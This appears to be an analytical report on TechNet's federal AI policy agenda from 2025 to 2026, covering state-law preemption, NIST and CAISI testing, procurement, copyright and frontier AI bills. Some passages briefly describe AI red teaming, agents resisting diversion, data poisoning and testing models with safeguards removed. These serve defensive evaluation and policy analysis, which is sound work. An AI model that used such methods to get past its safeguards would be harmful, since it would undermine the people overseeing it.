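# TechNet's federal AI policy agenda and its comments to the Trump administration

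## What TechNet is and what it has asked Washington for

TechNet is a US trade association of technology chief executives and senior executives. It calls itself bipartisan and lobbies Congress, the White House, federal agencies and state governments. Since Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, TechNet has set out its requests for federal AI policy in two formal comments to the administration and in a yearly statement of principles. It wants a single set of national rules in place of state AI laws, and its other requests cover copyright, visas, power lines and the detailed terms of government contracts.

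### Members and method

TechNet had over 100 member companies in October 2025, according to its *Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). TechNet's *Our Story* puts the number of people those companies employ at over five million.

TechNet's members cover most of the AI supply chain. Its *Member Announcements* list the model developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Liquid AI and Runway. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of advanced chips, joined in October 2024, according to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024). TechNet announced in 2026 that CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had joined, and its members also include the cloud company Nebius and the data center operator QTS. The top legal officers of Google and Amazon, two of the largest cloud providers, sit on TechNet's Executive Council, as do executives from Intuit, Box and Nasdaq.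 According to Axios, companies that grow large enough to care about Capitol Hill want a group like this for support and to fight off bills they dislike.

TechNet's chief executive, Linda Moore, is a Democratic political strategist who was deputy political director in the Clinton White House. Her staff lobby for what TechNet's *Benefits of Membership* calls "member-endorsed positions" through meetings, letters, testimony and fundraising events. A federal policy committee meets every month to discuss priority legislation and hear from someone in Congress or the administration. TechNet also runs political action committees that support candidates. In March 2026 it brought member executives to Washington to meet nearly 40 members of Congress.

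TechNet's positions have to suit members that compete with and buy from one another. A model developer, the cloud company that rents it chips and the startup that builds on its model do not want the same rules. Text that all of them can accept tends to be general and is weak evidence of what any single member wants.

### How the AI Action Plan came about

On 23 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told senior advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. In February the National Science Foundation, acting for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), published a request for information, a notice that invites written comments from the public before the government makes policy. It drew more than 10,000 comments. The White House published the plan in July 2025.

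TechNet welcomed the final plan the same day. Moore expressed strong support and thanked the administration for its "willingness to work with industry to establish best practices". The association added that the plan reflected many of its March recommendations, but did not name them. TechNet was one commenter among thousands, and the administration already favored lighter regulation, so much of the overlap would probably have existed without its comments.

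### The two comments

TechNet (2025) addressed its comment of 11 March to the National Science Foundation. It urged the administration to build on an executive order from Trump's first term, which had made technical standards, research money, workforce training, federal data and work with allies the priorities of US AI policy. Twelve headings follow:

- risk-based and sector-specific regulation
- technical standards
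- incentives for responsible AI
- preemption of state regulation
- research and workforce
- infrastructure
- "AI ready" government data
- common definitions
- privacy
- security
- procurement
- international coordination

Most of this agenda is based on risk-based regulation. TechNet argues that rules should impose heavy requirements only on uses of AI that could do serious harm, and that new rules should be added only where existing law leaves a gap. It also asked for safe harbors, which protect a company from legal penalties if it follows a stated practice, and for tax credits and grants for companies that invest in AI safety research.

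TechNet asked for preemption, meaning that federal law would override state law on the same subject. It wanted a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, until national standards were in place. It pointed to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for those standards. NIST is a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate companies.

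TechNet sent its comment of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, who had asked which federal rules were holding AI back. It made six core recommendations: modernize old regulations, clarify how existing rules apply to AI, set up regulatory sandboxes, build technical expertise inside agencies, preempt state regulation, and combat overregulation abroad. A sandbox is a supervised trial in which an agency waives certain rules for a limited time and collects data on the results. TechNet endorsed Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, which would have OSTP run such a program.

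The main new element was a long list of specific rules written on the assumption that a person is doing the work. For instance, when a commercial truck stops on the roadside, federal rules require someone to set out warning devices in three places within ten minutes, but a driverless truck has nobody to do it. The self-driving companies Aurora and Waymo petitioned in 2023 to use beacons mounted on the cab instead, and regulators have since granted a temporary waiver. TechNet wanted a permanent change and, more generally, wanted agencies to replace rules about methods with rules about results, such as collision rates.

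That argument is persuasive for warning triangles, and for limits on driving hours that exist because human drivers get tired, but less persuasive for some of the other examples. TechNet objected to cybersecurity standards that stop automated systems from taking control actions on critical infrastructure without human authorization, because waiting for approval could slow the response to an outage. In this case, the human check may be the safeguard itself and not a leftover from older technology. A rule about results would also require someone to define an acceptable failure rate for a power grid and to measure whether a system meets it before a failure happens.

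The October comment also raised export controls and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses export controls to restrict or license the sale of sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad. CAISI, the part of NIST that works with companies on testing AI models, was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

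### What changed between the 2025 and 2026 principles

TechNet's *2026 Federal Policy Principles* (2026) is a platform for both Congress and the administration. It covers 21 subjects, with privacy listed first and AI second. The AI section has five main headings: existing laws and a risk-based approach, responsible evaluations, bias, the security of advanced systems, and infrastructure. A two-page companion for Congress, TechNet's *2026 Federal Policy Agenda* (2026), links some of the requests to named bills.

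Much of the AI section repeats TechNet's *2025 Federal Policy Principles* (2025) word for word, and there are few edits. In both years TechNet opposed "shutdown" requirements for AI systems, lawsuits by private individuals, and any early mandate for independent audits.

| Subject in the AI section | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | A "consistent risk-based approach" to prevent a patchwork | The same, now with "federal preemption of state laws and regulations" |
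| The center at NIST | Support for the US AI Safety Institute and international work on AI safety | Support for a "non-regulatory entity" with a national security focus, such as CAISI |
| Federal research money | For "AI safety research and infrastructure" | For "AI security and standards research and infrastructure" |
| Advanced chips | No mandatory backdoors or licensing keys | Also no "right of first refusal", and no technical limits on chip sales in statute |
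| Copyright | No passage on AI training | Agencies should reaffirm that fair use applies to training |
| Sandboxes | No request | Federal sandboxes, above all in finance and healthcare |

TechNet had already asked the administration for preemption in March 2025, so the preemption edit is a smaller change than it looks. The 2026 text adds that where federal law already addresses a harm, it should displace additional or inconsistent state regulation. The change from "safety" to "security" and "standards" follows the administration's change of vocabulary. TechNet has an obvious reason to use the same words as the officials it lobbies, so the edit alone does not show that its members care less about safety research than they did.

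### Copyright, privacy, research and skills

Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. TechNet's March 2025 comments mention it in one sentence, while its October comments devote a section to it. There, TechNet asked federal agencies to reaffirm that fair use covers copying for "model training, research, or model evaluation" when the purpose is transformative, and to leave the statute unchanged. It also asked for federal rules to override any state regulation that reduces access to publicly available data. TechNet argues that models need large amounts of data and that domestic restrictions would give foreign competitors an advantage.

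Authors and publishers who have sued AI companies respond that a company that copies whole works to build a commercial product should pay for them. The two sides disagree about whether training makes something new out of a work or competes with it in the market. A supportive statement from an agency would help TechNet's members somewhat, but only judges can decide fair use, and they do so case by case.

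TechNet argues that a national privacy law would ease many of the public's worries about what AI systems do with personal data. About twenty states have their own privacy laws. TechNet wants Congress to replace them with one statute, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general, with no right for individuals to sue. Preemption is the contested part here too, because a federal law that displaces every state privacy law removes the strict ones along with the weak ones. Its value to consumers therefore depends on how strict Congress makes it.

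TechNet does want a larger government role in research funding. In March 2025 it asked for robust funding for NIST's laboratories, the Energy Department's Office of Science and regional technology hubs. It has also pressed for the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power, data and tools for researchers who could not afford their own. In its 2026 agenda TechNet asked Congress to fund the resource fully and to write CAISI into law, through bills such as the CREATE AI Act and the Future of AI Innovation Act. Both comments also request a National Digital Reserve Corps, a roster of outside specialists whom agencies could call on for digital and cybersecurity work.

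### Where TechNet and the administration disagree

TechNet did not criticize tariffs or mention visas in either of its two comments to the administration. It made those complaints in its principles, where they are among 21 subjects covered and are directed at Congress as much as the White House.

TechNet wrote that reliance on tariffs contributes to "a permanent state of uncertainty" and that the government should limit their use. It called the existing Section 301 tariffs on Chinese goods harmful because they raise prices for Americans. It also asked the administration to restore the exemption that let packages worth up to $800 enter the country duty-free. The administration defends tariffs as a way to bring manufacturing home and gain leverage over trading partners. TechNet also wants more chips made in the United States, but it prefers tax credits to tariffs.

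The immigration dispute concerns the H-1B, the main US visa for skilled foreign workers. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 charge on new petitions for workers outside the country, set to expire on 21 September 2026 (Jacobs, 2025, *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation*). A group including a healthcare business, labor unions and schools sued in October (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*). The administration argues that employers have used the visa to replace Americans with cheaper labor. TechNet argues that there are too few skilled workers and that "exorbitant fees" could shut startups out altogether. It wants a higher cap on H-1B visas, exemptions from the green card caps for people with advanced science and engineering degrees, and a visa that lets foreign graduates of US universities stay on. It also opposes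 selecting H-1B workers by salary across all occupations, and would instead give priority to sectors important to innovation.

The most detailed dispute is over government purchasing. TechNet asked in both comments for faster, simpler purchasing of commercial AI, and in October it praised the administration's progress on FedRAMP, the government-wide security review for cloud services. Then, on 6 March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for the whole government, released a draft of a standard contract clause for AI and took comments until 3 April (Letson, Fuentes and colleagues, *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*, 2026).

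TechNet filed its *Comments on Proposed GSAR Clause 552.239-7001, Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on the last day for comments. Its central complaint was that the clause would force companies to build and maintain a separate product for the government, and that small AI companies, which can least afford to do so, would stay away. Several of its objections concern ownership. TechNet read the draft's definition of "custom development" as broad enough to give the government a claim on fine-tuned models, which are models adapted to a task through further training. It feared that "data inputs" could include system prompts, the standing instructions developers use to shape a model's behavior. It also objected to a fully paid-up license because companies sell AI as a metered service, so there is no finished copy to pay off.

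The draft also included performance standards for truthfulness, historical accuracy, scientific objectivity and the absence of ideological judgment. TechNet answered that neutrality and bias are not technical standards with one agreed meaning, and that the result may depend on who runs the test. The government could also use its own benchmarks without disclosing them, so a company could fail a test it had never seen. One argument for secret tests is that a vendor that knows the questions can tune its model to them. In the same comment, TechNet itself objected to disclosing how its members test their own systems.

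TechNet did not reject every requirement, and it called the 72-hour deadline for reporting security incidents workable. The government has a clear interest in the other requirements, because an agency that puts sensitive material into a shared commercial service needs to know who can read it and whether the vendor will train on it. TechNet said existing reviews such as FedRAMP already provide most of that protection.

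GSA softened its proposed AI contract clause in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the agency pulled back from the sweeping license, exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, and capped what a contractor could owe for decommissioning a system. TechNet had objected on all three points, though it was not the only commenter. GSA also replaced a proposed ban on foreign AI components with a preference for language models from US companies, and asked for another round of comments.

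## One national AI rulebook in place of state laws

TechNet's case for national rules starts with existing federal laws against discrimination. A landlord who turns tenants away because of their race breaks the Fair Housing Act whether a clerk or an AI model made the decision. Similar laws cover jobs (Title VII of the Civil Rights Act), loans (the Equal Credit Opportunity Act) and health care (Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act). In its 2026 principles, TechNet argues that these laws forbid the conduct whatever tool someone used, and that agencies already know how to enforce them. It argues that separate AI duties on the same subjects would duplicate or contradict these laws, so new rules should fill only identifiable gaps. It wants extra disclosure duties only where the misuse or compromise of a system would probably deprive someone of life or liberty, or have significant legal effects.

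TechNet also wants the law to separate developers, which build AI systems, from deployers, such as banks and hospitals, which use them. Each would be responsible for the part it controls, since a developer rarely knows which applicants a bank rejects and the bank rarely knows how the model was trained. Developers would have to give deployers the information they need to comply. If a company followed the relevant law but its system still turns out to be biased, TechNet wants the law to presume that the company took reasonable care, though the other side could rebut this.

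TechNet opposes private lawsuits under AI laws because, in its view, they expose small and large companies to abusive litigation and strain the courts. But the Fair Housing Act, Title VII and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act all let individuals sue, and those suits are a large part of how the laws are enforced. An argument that existing law is enough therefore relies partly on private lawsuits, which TechNet does not want in new AI laws.

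Existing law also helps rejected applicants only if they can find out why they were rejected. Lenders must already give reasons when they refuse credit. In October 2025 TechNet told the administration that the credit rules rely on a kind of explainability "incompatible with machine learning", and asked regulators to clarify which explanations are acceptable. If regulators accepted vaguer explanations, existing law would protect borrowers less, which would weaken the argument for relying on it.

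### Performance-based rules and sandboxes

The rule on warning triangles, which a driverless truck cannot put out itself, is a good example of the rules TechNet wants to change. The triangles are meant to make approaching drivers notice a stopped truck in time. A performance-based rule would state that purpose, set a level of safety and accept any device that reaches it. TechNet says cab-mounted beacons have been at least as safe as triangles in testing and would also spare human truckers from walking along the shoulder of a highway.

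The temporary waiver for the beacons works much like a sandbox. TechNet also wants agencies to publish what they learn from such trials, collect it in a central repository and use it to rewrite or retire the original rule. Unless the rule changes, a company can depend on renewed waivers for years without knowing whether it will get the next one.

Beacons are an easy case because they can be compared with the triangle. TechNet also suggests that a self-driving system should have to show a safety record statistically equal or superior to that of human drivers. Fatal crashes are so rare per mile that a company would have to drive an enormous number of miles before anyone knew whether its system met that standard for deaths. Regulators could compare minor collisions instead, but they would then have to decide how well those predict fatal ones.

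In a federal sandbox, an agency can waive its own rules, but the waiver does not override state laws on the same subject unless Congress has said it does.

### How large the patchwork is

TechNet counted nearly 700 AI bills in state legislatures in 2024, and its October 2025 comment put the 2025 figure at over 1,000. It says that states define "automated decision systems" and "high-risk AI" in conflicting ways and require different disclosures, so a company with one national product has to run several compliance programs. A large company can hire more lawyers to do this, but a startup may stay out of the market.

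Opponents reply that most bills die. In 2025, 38 states adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation* (2025). That is roughly a tenth of the 1,000 bills TechNet cites, and the laws are spread over elections, health care, employment and consumer protection, so no single company has to comply with all of them. TechNet treated proposals as if they were legal requirements when it said in December 2025 that the bills were creating "a maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Still, a hundred new laws in a year is a lot, and companies do have to track bills that might pass.

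CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank report comparing state bills on frontier models through June 2026, found that the most heavily regulatory bills failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do became law.

Some of the inconsistency TechNet describes comes from federal agencies, so overriding state law would not fix it. In its October comment, TechNet complains that NIST, the Federal Trade Commission and the Defense Department define AI differently, so companies document the same system several times.

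### Which state laws would fall

In March and October 2025, TechNet asked for preemption through a moratorium on state legislation "related specifically to the development of frontier AI models". The March version would last until national standards existed, and the October version until both national standards and a federal regulatory framework existed. Both comments left room for states to address high-risk consumer uses where there was a clear gap and no existing rule applied.

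The AI section of the January 2026 principles contains no moratorium, and its test is whether federal law "already addresses a given harm or risk". This test is usually broader, but not for every law. It gives opposite results for California's law on frontier models and Colorado's law on high-risk decisions.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and how they protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier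 AI Goes Federal* compares SB 53 with similar laws elsewhere.

The 2025 wording targets this kind of law but leaves unclear whether a moratorium on "legislation" would only stop new laws or also suspend existing ones. By October, SB 53's survival depended on which reading applied. SB 53 is safer under the January test. No federal statute yet requires developers to manage catastrophic risks from frontier models, so SB 53 does not duplicate one.

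Colorado's 2024 law required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or insurance. Legislators later replaced it with SB 189, which Bullock (2026) describes in *Congress Should Do Something* as less onerous and friendlier to business. Neither version is mainly about frontier models, so the 2025 moratorium would not have affected Colorado.

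TechNet says federal civil rights law already covers bias in housing, employment, credit and health, and that further duties there would be "unnecessarily duplicative". On that reading, the January test would override most of Colorado's duties, even though the federal laws contain no equivalent duties written for AI. The test would also change how civil rights law usually works. Title VII, for instance, sets a minimum and lets states protect workers further.

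Congress has since produced two more wordings, one in the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act and one in the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill from July 2026. The table compares all four.

| Wording | California's SB 53 | Colorado's law |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, 2025: moratorium on state laws about frontier model development | Falls, if the moratorium covers existing laws | Stands |
| TechNet, January 2026: preemption where federal law already addresses a harm | Stands until Congress legislates on catastrophic risk | Mostly falls |
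| Great American AI Act draft: three-year preemption of laws "specifically regulating" model development | Falls for three years | Probably falls, according to Bullock |
| FRONTIER Act: preemption on the catastrophic risks that the bill itself covers | Largely falls | Probably stands |

Colorado is in the third row because the draft defines "development" to include setting training objectives, fine-tuning, and deciding before release whether a model is safe enough. Its placement is surprising, since the draft spares laws of general application and laws about what happens after deployment. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects courts to consider what a state law does in practice as well as what its text says.

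He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork. Federal law barred states from regulating slaughterhouses, and California argued that it was regulating only sales. The Court found that the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses. By the same reasoning, a state law on chatbots or hiring tools may count as a law about development if a company can obey it only by retraining its model. The Future of Privacy Forum is less sure how far the clause would extend, and notes that many state laws do not clearly separate development from deployment.

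### The federal attempts since 2025

The first attempt, a ten-year moratorium that Republicans put in the 2025 budget bill, was far broader than anything TechNet had requested that March. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It would have covered both SB 53 and the Colorado law. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn then agreed on a five-year version.

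TechNet applauded the deal as a pause on "state AI model development legislation" that would give Congress the chance to write a national framework. This description fit TechNet's own request better than the moratorium, which was never limited to model development. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Republicans tried again in November, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). That effort also failed. DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) describes criticism from both parties and resistance from some governors.

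President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that uses agency action and conditions on federal funding to discourage state AI laws but does not override them, according to Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025). The law firm told businesses to keep complying with applicable state laws. The order also called for a national standard that would leave states in charge of child safety, data center infrastructure and their own purchases and use of AI, according to Moore & Van Allen's *White House Executive Order*. TechNet called the order an important step, but its practical effect for TechNet's members was mostly to threaten states, since the state laws remained in force.

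In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but keep general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children. States could not regulate AI development at all, because the White House considers it "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. TechNet thanked the administration for its leadership and said it was "past time" for Congress to act. Most of its statement repeated its own requests, including a focus on high-risk uses and a central role for NIST.

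Preemption gained a Democratic supporter after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, in April 2026. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote that Mythos was her reason for joining Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had spent months looking for a Democrat to support preemption. They released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law that makes AI companies publish summaries of their training data.

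TechNet said the draft should help advance a "long-overdue conversation" about national rules, but did not endorse it. This is likely in part because the draft would require independent audits, which TechNet considers premature. In March 2025 TechNet had proposed a deal much less demanding for companies, in which they would voluntarily share what they knew about national security threats and the government would agree to preempt restrictive state rules.

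Seven weeks later, on 23 July, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a uniform standard for the largest developers. The sponsors had narrowed the preemption clause to the catastrophic risks that the bill regulates, so states would keep their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. This change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that had opposed the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*.

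The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since. By late September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs. As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed a general preemption of state AI laws. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends in January will expire, and its sponsors will have to start again with Democrats in control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change but thinks a federal standard is possible.

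### Why opponents defend state laws

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has contested every federal move toward preemption since December 2025. It argues that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Pat Garofalo makes the same point about the December order in American Economic Liberties Project's *Trump Administration Attempts to Bully States on Behalf of Big Tech* (2025), and adds that preemption would take away state legislators' power to protect their communities. The legal objection is to the method, and a statute would answer it, because Congress can override state law when it legislates within its powers, as it can for a product sold across state lines.

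A federal statute would not answer the objection that states have acted because Congress has not. On this view, federal law should set a minimum that states may exceed, as federal health privacy rules already do. That would guarantee some protection everywhere and let a state respond to a new harm without waiting for Congress. TechNet answers that it would also keep the patchwork of state laws, because companies would still have to track every state that went further. Both claims are correct, so the choice depends on how much the variation costs and how likely Congress is to keep its own rules up to date.

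There is little evidence of how much conflicting state laws cost companies. TechNet gives examples of conflicting terms in its argument for preemption but doesn't estimate their cost. For frontier models, the conflict looks small. Bullock finds the transparency provisions of the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially identical, so a company could probably publish one framework for all three. New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days, but a company can comply with all of them by meeting the shortest deadline that applies. Illinois also requires independent audits, which cost more. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a short framework in general terms, which suggests that the burden is light and perhaps that the law is weak.

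TechNet's claim is more plausible for laws on hiring, lending and other decisions. Those laws affect many more companies, including small ones, and differences in how they define "high-risk" can determine whether a product is covered at all. The moratorium TechNet requested in 2025 targeted frontier laws and would have left most of these other laws in place. The frontier laws have turned out to be the most alike, although none of the three existed when TechNet first made the request.

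The other main dispute is about timing. TechNet's 2025 wording would stop the states first and leave Congress to write standards later. In *Statement on Trump's Executive Order on Blocking State AI Laws*, Ruth Whittaker of the think tank Third Way agrees that the patchwork needs attention but wants the reverse order, and says Congress should first set durable safety standards. A pause that lasts "until" standards exist would never end if Congress never agreed on any, and companies that benefit from the pause would have less reason to press for an agreement.

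Passing both together does not entirely solve the problem. State laws have been much easier to pass than federal ones, so Bullock worries that broad preemption would freeze the rules of 2026 while the models keep improving. He still wants a federal law, because the Commerce Department can write detailed rules and supervise auditors better than any state agency can. He would prefer each federal duty to preempt only the state duties it replaces.

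So far, Congress has been more receptive to that trade than to a moratorium without federal duties. The moratorium received one vote in the Senate, while the FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties and the support of a former critic, though no committee has advanced it yet. Passing the act would be a partial win for TechNet, because its largest members would get a single set of rules for frontier models, but companies that use AI to screen tenants or job applicants would still have to follow each state's laws.

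## NIST, CAISI and the testing of AI models

TechNet wants a well-funded body at NIST, with no power to impose penalties, to write the technical parts of a national AI rulebook. The body would measure what AI models can do and set standards for testing them, and companies would work with it voluntarily.

TechNet held this view before Trump returned to office. In October 2024 it asked congressional leaders to write the US AI Safety Institute into law by the end of the year and to focus it on "measurement science" (TechNet, 2024). It argued that a statute would give the institute stability and keep it under congressional oversight. It also pointed to Britain's AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Act, and said American experts needed a secure position from which to promote American standards abroad. TechNet endorsed two bills for this purpose, the Future of AI Innovation Act and the AI Advancement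 and Reliability Act, but Congress passed neither. TechNet said several of its members already belonged to the institute's consortium and were helping to develop the institute's safety guidelines.

TechNet kept supporting the institute after the Trump administration renamed it CAISI. In October 2025 TechNet asked the administration to have CAISI lead work with allies on common standards and also "guard against burdensome international regulations". Foreign governments will rely on CAISI's test results only if they think it is neutral, and they have less reason to think so if it also lobbies against their laws.

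In its 2026 principles, TechNet says a body such as CAISI should lead international efforts to write "AI operation, security, and audit standards". TechNet's main argument against compulsory audits is that such standards do not exist yet, so it is asking for work that would remove that objection. It does not say how to judge when the standards are good enough.

### The presumption of adequacy

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is voluntary guidance on finding and handling the risks of AI systems. It sorts the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and leaves each organization to decide how much risk it will accept. In its October 2025 comment, TechNet proposed giving the framework legal weight in three steps:

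1. Federal agencies formally accept the framework as a way for a company to show due care, meaning that it took reasonable precautions.
2. NIST publishes "crosswalks" that match the framework to existing laws, regulations and safety standards, so that a company can see which legal duties each practice helps to meet.
3. NIST drafts a model "presumption of adequacy". Regulators that adopt it treat a company that follows the framework as meeting its key obligations.

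A bank that uses an AI model to screen loan applications now has to work out for itself what fair lending law requires of the model. With a crosswalk, it could look up the relevant practices, follow them and show the records to its regulator, which would presume that the bank had complied. The bank would save on legal advice and have a defense if something went wrong. Small lenders would probably gain the most, since they have fewer lawyers.

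The regulator would lose some leverage because it would have to explain why following the framework was not enough. That could be hard because the framework describes a process. A bank can map, measure and manage its risks conscientiously and still run a model that turns away too many qualified applicants from one group.

TechNet does not say who would check that a company follows the framework, or what evidence would defeat the presumption. On privacy it asks for less, an affirmative defense for companies whose written policy reasonably conforms to NIST's Privacy Framework. A company that raises an affirmative defense normally has to prove it.

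NIST could not put the proposal into effect alone. It does not enforce the laws in question, so every agency would have to accept NIST's interpretation of that agency's rules. The proposal could also change how NIST writes its guidance. In March 2025, TechNet praised the AI RMF as the product of open collaboration with industry and researchers, but companies would have a much stronger reason to fight over the wording if it determined their liability.

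### TechNet's advice on the testing standard

In its most technical filing, TechNet asks for a more demanding standard than the one NIST had outlined. In 2025 NIST released an outline of a "zero draft" on testing and evaluating AI. A zero draft is an early text meant to give standards bodies a head start. NIST described the planned document as an overarching framework to help people design tests for their own systems. TechNet (2025) sent its comments on 12 September, the deadline for the first public draft.

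The outline put most of the specific testing methods in an appendix, including red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. TechNet wanted red teaming in the main text as a core step for high-risk systems. It suggested using machine learning to create a test environment that learns how to defeat an autonomous system while the system learns to cope. It also wanted the attackers to work with the defenders to make sure each flaw is fixed and the fix works.

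TechNet asked for a separate section on AI agents, which take actions without a person directing each one. Testers would check whether an agent can safely use databases, outside software and other agents, and whether it keeps to its objective when someone tries to divert it. They would continue testing after release and run further tests whenever key measurements changed. Developers would document a model's origin, training data, architecture and components, because a poisoned dataset or an open-source library that someone has tampered with can compromise a model before anyone tests it.

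Two other requests concern how to report results. TechNet wanted a severity scale for AI flaws, modeled on the one security teams use for ordinary software, and a library of mathematically defined metrics. It argued that calling a model "robust" or "fair" means little without an agreed way to measure either. The library was supposed to let people compare models from different vendors, but TechNet also wanted each organization to choose the metrics that suited its circumstances. If vendors choose different metrics, nobody can compare their results, so at least a few metrics would have to be common to all.

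This is good advice, and much of it would be expensive to follow. It would also bind nobody, because the standard is voluntary.

### Access in exchange for preemption

In March 2025, TechNet proposed that companies voluntarily share information on national security threats in exchange for preemption. The proposal also covered "access, where appropriate". TechNet wanted its proposed tax credits to reward companies that joined voluntary safety testing. It also wanted the government to favor companies with existing agreements to advance third-party testing for national security risks when awarding contracts.

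Under this trade, a company could stop sharing whenever it decided that access was no longer appropriate, but states would remain blocked until Congress changed the law again.

Besides confining extra disclosure duties to high-risk uses, TechNet sets three limits in its 2026 principles on what government should demand:

- **Audits.** Independent audits should not be mandatory yet. If they came before the standards, TechNet says, they could create national security threats, expose trade secrets and produce inaccurate reports. Any later audit rules should focus on systems already on the market.
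- **Shutdown.** Laws should avoid "shutdown" requirements, because they would discourage companies from building on AI models and distort global competition. TechNet does not define the term.
- **Access.** Regulators do not need "unfettered access" to proprietary models to judge their safety. Disclosure of training data, for example, could reveal confidential information about companies and their customers.

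The security concern is reasonable, since every outsider with access to a model is another person a spy could bribe or hack. But it is a better argument for strict conditions on auditors than for having none. Companies that let in government testers or contractors already run a similar risk.

### From testing agreements to emergency orders

During the first half of 2026 the government mostly stayed within those limits. On 5 May CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had put rapid innovation first. CAISI can test models before and after their public release, and it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. Digital Policy Alert's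 *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may also hand over versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. These help testers find out what a model could do for someone who got past its protections. The government obtained this access without giving the companies the preemption TechNet had wanted in return.

An executive order followed on 2 June. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reported that Trump had backed away from an expected order in May because of concerns about regulation. Under the final version, developers may give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump Administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the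 order expressly rules out any intent to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. TechNet applauded the order's "collaborative, innovation-driven approach to cybersecurity". In its statement, TechNet praised partnership between government and industry in general terms and did not mention early access.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary process, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026). Several large technology companies reviewed a draft in Washington on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish it, so only companies that might take part would know the details.

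Both bills from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan exceed the limits TechNet proposes. The table compares TechNet's principles with the FRONTIER Act, whose text is available through LegiScan, and the Great American AI Act draft, as described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

| TechNet's 2026 principles | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
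|---|---|---|
| No mandatory third-party audits yet | Licensed auditors examine large developers twice a year | Yearly audits of large developers, plus licensed assessments of the very largest at least every six months |
| No "shutdown" requirements | None in the sponsors' summary | Commerce Secretary may suspend or restrict a model |
| No "unfettered access" for regulators | Auditors see company materials and report to CAISI | Auditors see whatever is reasonably necessary, and officials can obtain the licensed assessors' full reports |
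| Enhanced disclosure only for high-risk uses | Public report with each new frontier model | Public report with each new frontier model |
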